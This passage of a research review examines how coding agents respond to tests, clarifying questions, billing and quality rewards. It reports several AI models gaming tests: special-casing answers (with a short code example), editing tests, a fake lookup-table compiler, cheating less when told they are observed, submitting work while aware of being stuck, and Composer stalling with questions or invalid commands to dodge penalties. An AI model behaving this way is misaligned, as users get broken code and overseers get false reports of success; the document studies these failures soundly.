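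Claude bypassed 4 of the 24 parts in its runs with tests, all after the researchers had removed the warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed 16 of 24, and did so in every run where it used the tests, with or without the warning. The one exception was a run in which it opened the help text for the tests but never ran them. It finished in about nine minutes and delivered a library that passed 161 tests, much like its libraries from the first condition. This suggests that running the tests matters more than having access to them, but it is only one very short run.

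In four other runs, Claude built a library that passed all 222 tests, so inability doesn't explain its bypasses. GPT-5.5's case is less clear, because none of its runs combined a near-perfect score with a library that the demo fully used. Putting the behaviour in the demo may have been the only way it could reach that score. In one run it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like a choice. But such remarks are weak evidence, because Claude also wrote of finding the minimum that the tests required in a run where its demo used the library for all four parts.

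The sample is small, with one task and three runs for each combination of agent and condition. Ma and colleagues say that their experiment shows the behaviour exists but does not measure how common it is. Each agent also had its own built-in instructions and tools, so the difference between them may not come from the models alone. The second and third conditions differed in several parts of the instructions, so something other than the warning may have protected Claude's libraries.

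The comparison with the first condition has another weakness. Agents without the tests delivered no demo for the tests to run on, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library. The zeros in those rows therefore aren't evidence that the agents would have avoided a bypass in a demo of their own. The demos also affect the scores. When the researchers corrected one that did some of the library's work, GPT-5.5's score for that run fell from 170 to 148.

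The agents with tests also had the original table's demo pages, and Claude worked much longer with the tests, 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 without them. The extra material and time may account for some of the improvement in its scores. Neither would obviously lead an agent to leave its own library unused, so the tests remain the most likely cause of the bypasses.

### Programs that pass simple tests and fail combined ones

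*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of programs. Its 30 tasks run from a reader for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. The specification requires the features to work together, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

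For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in one query. One agent wrote separate code for each operation, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues measure this difference as a gap:

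gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

This database has a gap of 65 percentage points (100 − 35). The fault is structural because its operations share no record of which columns exist. A developer who added another operation would probably run into the same problem.

#### Larger programs

Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues put the increase at 28 points per tenfold increase in code size in their abstract and at 27 in the main text. The main text specifies that the figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. With the lower figure, the expected increase from a program of L₁ lines to one of L₂ lines is:

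increase in gap = 27 × log₁₀(L₂ / L₁)

Doubling a program's length adds about 8 points to the gap. The trend is loose (R² = 0.21), so a program's length is a poor predictor of its gap. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

Part of the trend may come from larger tasks having fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about 10 tests per 1,000 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about 1 per 1,000. The benchmark doesn't vary length and test density separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

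#### More search

Zhao and colleagues tested three search methods, programs that repeatedly ask an agent for a new version of its code, and found that none reliably closed the gap. One method built on the version with the best visible score and explored several branches. Another improved a single version step by step, and the third did the same but kept the best version so far. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grew as the search went on.

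The search can even discard the better program. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into a form the computer can run. It produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test inputs and looked up the stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method chose the second program as the final product because it had the higher visible score.

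In an earlier study, the same group asked agents to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents could measure each piece of code on its own, while the researchers also measured it inside a complete program. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26.4 points higher on the agents' measure than on the researchers', and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

The researchers also had agents review their own work for signs of such shortcuts, but the results were inconsistent. Reviews after a random 15% of steps reduced the share of tasks that improved only on the agents' measure from 78.5% to 61.5%. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not reduce it. On a second set of problems, reviews after each new best score raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

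#### More tests

Developers often respond to such failures by writing more tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to about three tests.

### Does a gap show gaming or inability?

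Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, since a program that followed the specification would pass both sets of tests. But making features work together is harder than building them one at a time, so a programmer of limited skill who tried to follow the specification would also tend to pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones.

The researchers' results suggest that both causes occur. When they examined programs by hand, they rarely found deliberate exploits like the fake compiler. Far more often, the features didn't work together or the program missed unusual cases. The researchers say the database failure was not deliberate. The database improved when the agent could see more tests, so the agent could do better than its first attempt. The compiler did not improve, and the researchers think combining features is sometimes too hard for the agent.

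A gap can also come from something that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled almost all valid programs, even those that combined several features, but it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, which could not reveal this fault because it checks only that valid programs work.

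Held-out tests are an imperfect way to detect gaming even on short puzzles. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial agents 145 puzzles with clear descriptions and hid some of the tests. Only nine of the agents' programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest attempts that were too slow for the largest case or missed an unusual one. Three other programs, all from Claude Code, passed every test with a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem.

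Giving the same agent the same task without the visible tests would better separate gaming from inability. Its held-out score should rise if the tests had drawn it away from the specification, and stay the same or fall if it lacked ability. SpecBench doesn't include this comparison, so its gaps between visible and held-out scores mostly show that visible tests overstate how well a program works, without showing why.

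*Building to the Test* compares runs with and without tests. Without the tests, the agents missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours, so the tests clearly helped agents make the table work. But the agents without tests put their effort into a library, as the user had asked. Tests can therefore improve the behaviour they measure while making the structure of the code worse.

### Tests that contradict the request

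Gaming is easier to identify when no program that follows the instructions can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, and told models to follow the descriptions. The researchers counted any pass as cheating, because a program could pass only by violating the instructions.

Suppose the shop's description sets the price of two parcels at 10 euros, but one test expects 11. A model can pass with one extra line:

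```python
def price(kind, n):
    if kind == "parcel" and n == 2: return 11
    return n * RATES[kind]
```

This is called special-casing. A developer who finds the line later can't tell whether it is a mistake or a real rule about pairs of parcels. Other models edited the test, although the instructions forbade it.

In a second version of each task, two tests contradict each other, for example with one expecting 10 and the other 11 for the same order. Some models still passed both tests, in one case by counting calls to a function and changing the answer on the second call.

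The models are from 2025, so their cheating rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5, for example, cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one test was wrong, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. The comparisons between conditions are still useful because they show how the same model responded to different wording, test access and feedback.

Stricter instructions can reduce cheating on faulty tests. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the description and leave the tests alone. Under the strictest instructions, which told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test and not to shape the code to fit it, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Their performance on the solvable versions did not drop significantly. The effect was smaller in real software projects,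 where stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

**Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests avoided most of that loss. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent special-casing.

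**Repeated feedback.** Some models had several attempts at each software task and saw which tests had failed. On average, this increased honest solutions of ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

Another version let models stop and flag the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models solved only slightly fewer ordinary tasks. Much of the two OpenAI models' cheating seems to have happened because they had no other accepted way to finish. But the instruction also told models to use the flag if they found errors in the task, so it may have worked partly by hinting that errors were possible.

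### Newer models

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh ran the impossible puzzles on three newer Claude models in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the puzzles with one wrong test, compared with 5.6% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. None of the three passed a puzzle with contradictory tests, because they cheated only by special-casing, and a special case can't satisfy two tests that expect different answers for the same input. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2025 because these models had different tools and fewer attempts.

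Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and repeated 60 of the puzzles with one wrong test.

| Added sentence | Puzzles on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record of the session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The model solved the ordinary versions as often as before. Three of the four sentences don't mention the special-casing that the model used. One of those says only that someone will review the work, and another only that the session is recorded. Yet each of the three prevented most of the cheating. This suggests that the model already had some information about which shortcuts a reviewer would reject, but didn't reliably use it under the standard instructions. The explicit ban had the largest effect, but the differences between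 the four sentences are too small to rank them with confidence.

An instruction against cheating doesn't work for every model or task. The summary page *Reward Hacking* also covers impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. On these tasks, the instruction reduced the cheating rate of Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

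Developers and outside testers have reported mixed results for other recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR used ordinary software tasks, so its finding isn't limited to impossible ones.

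### Do more capable models fit their code to tests more often?

More capable models generally cheated more in the study by Zhong and colleagues and had smaller gaps in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict.

A model passes an impossible task only if it tries a shortcut and the shortcut works:

cheating rate = share of tasks where it tries a shortcut × share of those attempts that succeed

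A stronger model can have a higher cheating rate than a weaker one even if it tries to cheat less often, because the rate counts only successful attempts. Suppose a weaker model tries a shortcut on 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time, for a cheating rate of 30%. A stronger model that tries on only 40% of tasks but succeeds 90% of the time has a rate of 36%. Zhong and colleagues did not measure attempts and success rates separately, but they found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. They suggest that a model may need to understand the code before it can take even a shortcut.

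In SpecBench, capability mainly affects the held-out score, because almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the two scores is therefore close to 100% minus the held-out score, so a model that passes 80% of the held-out tests has a gap of about 20 points. Stronger models have smaller gaps mainly because their programs pass more held-out tests. This doesn't show that they are less willing to exploit a test when they can't solve the task.

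In EvilGenie, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in about 1 of 145 cases on puzzles with clear descriptions, but did so on four of the nine puzzles whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. A capable model rarely needs a shortcut on a puzzle it can solve, but its ability helps little when the tests reject a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues add that a falling rate of hard-coding on a fixed benchmark may only mean that models now do it on harder tasks instead.

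Cheating also depends on more than a model's capability. Even in ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than either the stronger or the weaker model in its family. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute also found that capability is not the only cause, and that training techniques substantially affect how a model cheats.

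## How does the cost of a follow-up request change the code?

When a request leaves something out, a coding assistant can ask the user or guess. Asking adds an exchange right away. If the assistant guesses wrong, the mistake stays in the code until someone corrects it. The more money, time or training reward an exchange uses up, the more often guessing looks like the better choice.

### When a question is worth asking

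Suppose a guess is right with probability q, a wrong guess costs R to find and repair, and a question costs c. Then:

average cost of guessing = (1 − q) × R

cost of asking = c

Asking is worthwhile when c < (1 − q)R, where c is the time a question takes, q is the chance that a guess is right, and R is the time needed to repair a wrong guess. In the shop example, the owner hasn't said whether the 9 euros for express delivery is per item or per order. If "per item" has a 70% chance of being right and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to repair, guessing adds an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes of repair work. A question is worth asking if it takes the owner one minute, but not if it holds up the work for an hour.

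This assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If only a share *a* of them do, the assistant still has to guess after the others, and asking is worthwhile only when c < a(1 − q)R. If half the questions get useful answers, the limit in the example falls from 6 minutes to 3.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations in much the same way. A model gets 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then loses points for the tokens it used and for questions that didn't help. In tests on factual questions and product recommendations, models with similar accuracy differed in efficiency.

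In programming, R also depends on the structure of the code. If the express rule sits in one function, the repair may take 5 minutes instead of 20, and the limit falls from 6 minutes to 1.5. Wrong guesses are quicker to fix in well-structured code, so questions matter most where the code is hard to change.

An assistant can also avoid the choice by building both readings:

```python
def price(kind, n, per_order=False):
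    if kind == "express" and per_order: return RATES[kind]
    return n * RATES[kind]
```

This saves a question today, but the shop needs only one of the two rules, so every later developer has to work around an option that nobody uses.

### Counting later changes

Good structure also trades a cost now against a cost later. Suppose tidy code takes extra effort e to write and saves s at each of n later changes. It is worth writing when:

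e < n × s

If Program A's table takes 5 minutes longer to plan than Program B's formulas but saves 4 minutes at each price change, it has saved time overall by the second change. For a script that someone will run once and delete, the number of changes n is zero, so Program B is the sensible choice.

A reward given after one turn scores every program as if n were zero, as it is for that script, so later savings don't affect the score. If the reward also doesn't depend on effort, Programs A and B score the same. If it penalises time or tokens and the tidy version uses more of them, training favours Program B.

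### How one-turn rewards discourage questions

When the reward comes from tests and nobody can reply, asking a question gets a reward of 0 and guessing gets an average reward of q. Now suppose a simulated user can reply, the reply always leads to a correct program, and each exchange reduces the reward by k. Asking then gets 1 − k, which is more than guessing gets when k < 1 − q. If q = 0.7, training with any deduction above 0.3 favors guessing.

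Human ratings may discourage questions too. Raters usually compare two next replies without seeing what would follow. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore prefer a complete answer built on an assumption to a clarifying question. They propose that raters answer the question and read the model's next reply before judging. If the question and a direct answer do equally well, raters should prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

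The test used short factual questions, with simulated users in place of raters. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave users the answers they wanted more often after this training than after training on one-turn preferences, scoring 4–5% higher on a combined measure of precision and coverage. The result supports scoring a second turn, but it doesn't show that real raters have the suspected bias, because none took part.

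Finished models rarely ask questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. The models tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers blame training that rewards direct answers. That explanation fits the arithmetic, but comparing finished models can't confirm it. The requests were also general, not programming tasks.

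#### Rewards that look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, replaced the one-turn reward with an estimate of how the whole conversation will go. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation several times:

reward for a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that follow it

A conversation's score combines the quality of the final result, a deduction for the tokens the user has to read and write, and an AI judge's rating for engagement.

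Ignoring the judge's mark, suppose that a correct program earns 1, minus 0.1 for a short conversation or 0.4 for one with a correction. A guess that is right with probability q = 0.7 then earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 on average. If asking a question deducts 0.15 and always leads to the right program, it earns 0.85, so training favours asking. A one-turn reward would have given the guess 0.7 on average and the question 0.

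The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it on 600 coding problems with a simulated user. The average pass rate was 9.3% for the original model, 11.0% when it was instructed to ask questions, and 14.0% for the best trained version, which also used about 15% fewer tokens than the original. The judge's mark may have rewarded questions directly, so the effect of looking ahead is harder to isolate in the coding results. A comparison on document editing isolates it better. Rewards based on one to three turns ahead gave better results than the same measures applied to the immediate reply.

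A reward like this can give tidy code some value only if the simulated user asks for changes to the same program and untidy code makes those changes longer or less successful. With a horizon of three turns, n can't exceed three. Wu and colleagues measured whether the final code passed its tests, not how it was built.

### When software agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software and half database queries. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two requirements that contradict each other. The agents could call a tool that answered any question about one of the gaps. The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, so q was close to zero and a question was worth almost any amount of time or effort.

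On the software tasks, the four models passed 67–85% with full information and 1–9% when they had to ask for what was missing. This drop makes the models' asking look worse than it was, because they resolved 24–36% of the gaps but had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four in only 1.5% of attempts.

Giving the models a way to ask was clearly not enough, although permission to stop and involve a person had sharply reduced cheating by two models in ImpossibleBench. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

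Newer models do much better when told to ask. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built 100 pieces of software based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Each agent first questioned a simulated client, with no limit on how long, then built the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, with 67% of its programs passing every test. It also scored highest, at 87.5%, when the researchers questioned it about the client's requirements. Models that understood the requirements better also built more working programs (a correlation of 0.89 across nine models), though stronger models may simply do better at both. The benchmark doesn't show how often these models would ask unprompted, because the instructions required them to ask and questions carried no penalty.

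#### Early and late questions

The cost of a wrong guess, R, usually grows as an agent works, because the agent builds more code on the same assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by withholding one piece of information and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. The later it arrived, the more of the agent's earlier work was unnecessary.

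On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in 78% of cases when they received the missing information a tenth of the way through. Success fell to 50% when it arrived at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as when it never arrived (40%). Delay did less harm in code repair. When the missing information was a rule the code had to obey, success fell from 81% at the earliest point to 68% at the latest, and was 56% without the information, so a late question is still better than none in such cases. The code results come from only 18 task variants.

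An agent may not know what information is missing until it has explored its environment, so asking every question at the start doesn't solve the problem. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

### Setting the price of a question in training

A trainer who wants a model to ask questions also has to keep it from asking about everything. One way is to deduct a fixed amount from its reward for each exchange with the user. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), Yao, Cen and colleagues found on tasks other than coding that this reduces the demands on users but can also make results worse, because the model stops gathering information it needs. They instead penalised only consecutive requests to the user with no other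 information-gathering in between.

Other researchers base the reward on the quality of the question. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of +0.3 for a question that found a gap and −0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. If a question has a chance p of finding a gap, it earns 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. At the end of the episode, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The reward did not depend on the finished code, but the model passed more tasks after training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa.

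Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, based the penalty for each question on the effort a simulated user needed to answer it. They deducted 0.1 from the reward for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that required research, and added 0.05 if all the questions were easy to answer. In early trials without the deductions or the bonus, the model asked 4.65 questions per task, and about half were good. With only the deductions, it asked 0.81 per task, and 90% were good. Adding the bonus raised this to 1.10, with 93% good. In a test that involved finding the functions to change, the fully trained model asked questions on every vague request but seldom on precise ones.

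The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on real software problems. The trained model asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79%. But it solved 71% of the problems and the untrained version solved 70%, so the extra questions did little for correctness. Participants criticised both versions for over-engineered changes. There is little evidence on how questions affect the structure of code, and these comments don't suggest an improvement.

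#### A budget instead of a price

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, let the training program find the price. They set a budget for the average number of questions per problem and adjusted the charge after each batch of attempts:

new charge = old charge + 0.1 × (average questions asked − budget)

The charge can't fall below zero. If the budget is 0.5 questions and the model asks 0.9 on average, the charge rises by 0.04, and it keeps rising until the model asks fewer.

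Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on short programming problems whose descriptions were deliberately unclear, incomplete or contradictory. The table gives results on new problems, with ranges where two training runs differed.

| Budget | Questions per problem | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3–71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 | 74.8–76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 (better run) | 76.4–77.8% |

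Training with a budget of 0 or 0.25 made the model worse. With a budget of 0.75, the model made fewer follow-up requests than before training and passed more tests. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain. Part of the gain at 0.75 came from better programming, because training improved the code even when the budget was too loose to constrain the model.

Follow-up requests carried a penalty only during training. In the tests, the model could ask freely, but the versions trained on tight budgets still asked less. A training penalty can therefore keep reducing how often a model asks, even after the penalty is removed.

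Rajput and Vogelstein counted individual questions, not messages, because a model that pays by the message can put several questions into one.

#### Which questions are worth the price

Asking more questions does not always help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks questions before a separate agent starts work. They rewarded questions that were new, specific, answerable and likely to affect whether the agent succeeded. Given 250 incomplete bug reports, the agent solved 22.4% of them with no questions, 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% after an average of 3.0 from CLARITI. With the full reports, it solved 41.6%. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions.

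All these rewards favour questions that help a program work. The answer to "Will you add more kinds of delivery?" could decide between Program A and Program B, but both pass today's tests, so a reward based on those tests gives the question no value. The same problem affects methods that need no training. *CONTRA* (2026), for example, chooses questions by checking which choices would change the program's behaviour. It leaves the effect on developer effort and code quality over longer sessions to future work.

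### Training on live users

Simulated users answer promptly and never lose patience. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users instead. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its usual benchmarks to catch any decline before releasing the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours.

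Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor's account includes no sample sizes or margins of error.

The first two measures are closer to what users want than a set of tests is. A dissatisfied follow-up is direct evidence of a wrong guess, so a reward that counts it penalizes the model for part of R. But most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so it misses most later changes. An edit can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely, and a user who gives up may send no message.

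Composer also found ways to exploit this reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not lose points. Suppose an edit that stays earns 1, an edit the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of staying earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a question scores better. If the task is still hard after the user replies, another question again scores better than an edit.

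Cursor wants the model to ask about unclear requests, but this reward never began to discourage questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. Asking is useless in tests with no user, but under this reward it was a safe way to avoid work. In both cases, the number of questions depended on how they affected the reward as well as on what the user had left unclear.

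### Paying by the request and by the token

Users also pay for exchanges, and how they are charged matters as well as how much. Until June 2026, GitHub charged for its assistant Copilot by the request. According to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, each interaction with a model used one "premium request", multiplied by a factor that was higher for more powerful models. Since June 1, most users have paid by the token instead, for both the text the model reads and the text it writes. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old system a quick question and several hours of autonomous work could cost the user the same amount, and that it could no longer absorb the difference.

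The ask-or-guess model shows how the two prices differ when we count only money and leave out the user's time. Under request billing, asking a question always uses one extra request for the user's answer, while guessing uses one only if the guess is wrong and the user has to correct it. If the probability of guessing right is q = 0.7, asking costs 1 extra request and guessing costs 0.3 on average. Guessing is cheaper unless it is certain to be wrong.

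Under token billing, asking a question usually costs much less than correcting a wrong guess. If a question uses 20,000 tokens, redoing the work uses 400,000, and a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing uses an average of 0.3 × 400,000 = 120,000 extra tokens, six times as many as asking. A question costs more late in a long session because the model has to reread a longer conversation.

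The table sets out what each price would encourage. These are predictions from the incentives, not findings.

| | Price per request | Price per token |
|---|---|---|
| User | Puts many requirements into one request and skips small ones, such as a request to tidy up | Sends small requests more freely, but avoids long runs and long conversations |
| Assistant | Guesses more, if the user tells it to finish in one go | Writes and checks less, if the user tells it to save tokens |
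| Vendor | Earns the same from a short run as from a long one, so gains from short runs | Passes on the cost of long runs, so has less reason to limit them |

The price of a follow-up request can change the assistant's code only through people's choices, such as the user's instructions, the vendor's settings or the rewards used in later training. The assistant doesn't pay the bill and may not know the price. The price also matters less while the user has unused allowance in their plan. Copilot Pro, for example, costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits.

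Token billing doesn't clearly favour maintainable code. A separate request to merge two duplicated formulas is cheap, but the user also pays for the extra reasoning that can improve structure. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 5.5's better-structured code cost about four times as much. Under request billing, the vendor pays for that extra reasoning.

#### Keeping one request open

Some users of request-billed assistants found a way to make follow-ups free. Glama's *Interactive Feedback MCP* describes a tool for the coding assistants Cursor, Cline and Windsurf. The user instructs the assistant to call the tool whenever it has a question or is about to finish. The tool opens a window where the user can type a reply, and the assistant continues within the same paid request until the user leaves the window empty. According to the description, this can greatly reduce the number of premium requests.

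*MCP Interactive Service*, a discussion on Cursor's user forum, describes a similar tool. Cursor allowed 25 tool calls per request at the time. The tool's developer had usually used only three to five of them, but could use all 25 with the tool. In the ask-or-guess model, the tool removes the extra charge for a question, so asking takes only the user's time. People can then correct a plan before the assistant writes the code, and ask for a tidy-up afterwards without paying for another request.

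Despite the claim of significantly better code in its title, the discussion contains no measurements, and neither does GitHub's announcement. Copilot's pricing change could provide a test, because some annual subscribers stayed on request billing while monthly subscribers moved to token billing. A researcher could compare how the two groups' code changed after June 1, as He and colleagues did for projects that adopted Cursor. The comparison would be confounded, because GitHub raised the multipliers for annual subscribers on the same day and people chose their own plans.

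### Do questions make users check less?

Questions can also change what the user does next. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one immediately. The study's software assembled the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance and the researchers had checked. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one week.

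| | Answered questions first | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked less. They also accepted flaws more often in parts of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in parts that none had covered (43%). The questions asked about preferences, and the recommendations followed those preferences but broke a different requirement.

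Both groups saw equally flawed recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of questions, which is fewer mistakes. Users accepted 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them, so questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the flaws before fewer get past the user. For example, if 30% of an assistant's answers are flawed without questions, users accept a flawed answer in 0.30 × 39% = 11.7% of cases. With questions, the share of flawed answers has to fall below 22.5% to improve on that, since 0.225 × 52% = 11.7%.

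The figures may differ for developers, who can run tests as well as read the code. Even after a hurried review, tests would catch many wrong programs, but not Program B's duplicated formula. So if developers also check less after answering questions, the structure of the code is likely to suffer more than its correctness.

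## Can maintainability be made part of the reward?

Trainers can add a measure of code quality to the reward, and models trained this way usually do better on that measure. There is less evidence that their code becomes easier to change. The available measures are all proxies for maintainability, and some give their best score to a program that does nothing.

### What a quality score can measure

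Static analysis tools report problems such as unused variables, missing type annotations and functions with too many branches, and a trainer can turn the number of warnings into a score. This is quick and needs no tests, but a model can remove a warning without improving the code. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

Complexity scores count things like branches, nesting and lines. The Maintainability Index, for example, combines a program's length, its cyclomatic complexity and a count of its operators and operands. Kadam cites a case in which almost empty output scored 100% on it. A model could also lower complexity per function by splitting a long function into arbitrary pieces, which might be no easier to follow. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity scores added little information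 after the researchers controlled for size.

A language model acting as judge can consider names, structure and a project's conventions, which counting can't measure. But in one test that Kadam cites, judges' readability scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another, judges changed their scores when someone renamed variables or added comments, so a model trained against such a judge might learn to make the same edits. The judge in Kadam's own experiments did better. It used a detailed marking scheme and a correction for length, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the average rating of two people.

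Trainers can also build a reward model from people's ratings of code. According to Masud and colleagues, its scores can become less reliable as the assistant changes during training. A study Kadam cites found that models that learned to judge readability from human-written code agree only weakly with developers about the readability of AI-written Java.

Testing whether someone can successfully modify the program later would be more direct, but it requires at least one extra task for every program.

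### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The simplest way to combine quality with correctness is a weighted sum:

reward = α × Q + (1 − α) × T

Q is a quality score from 0 to 1, T is the share of tests passed, and α is the weight on quality. A gated reward counts quality only after the program has passed every test:

reward = (1 − α) + α × Q if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

The table applies both formulas to three of the shop programs. Program A keeps the rates in one table, Program B repeats them in two formulas, and Program C charges 5 euros for any number of parcels. The quality scores are invented. C gets a high score because it is a single short line.

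| Program | T | Q | Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | Gated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0 |

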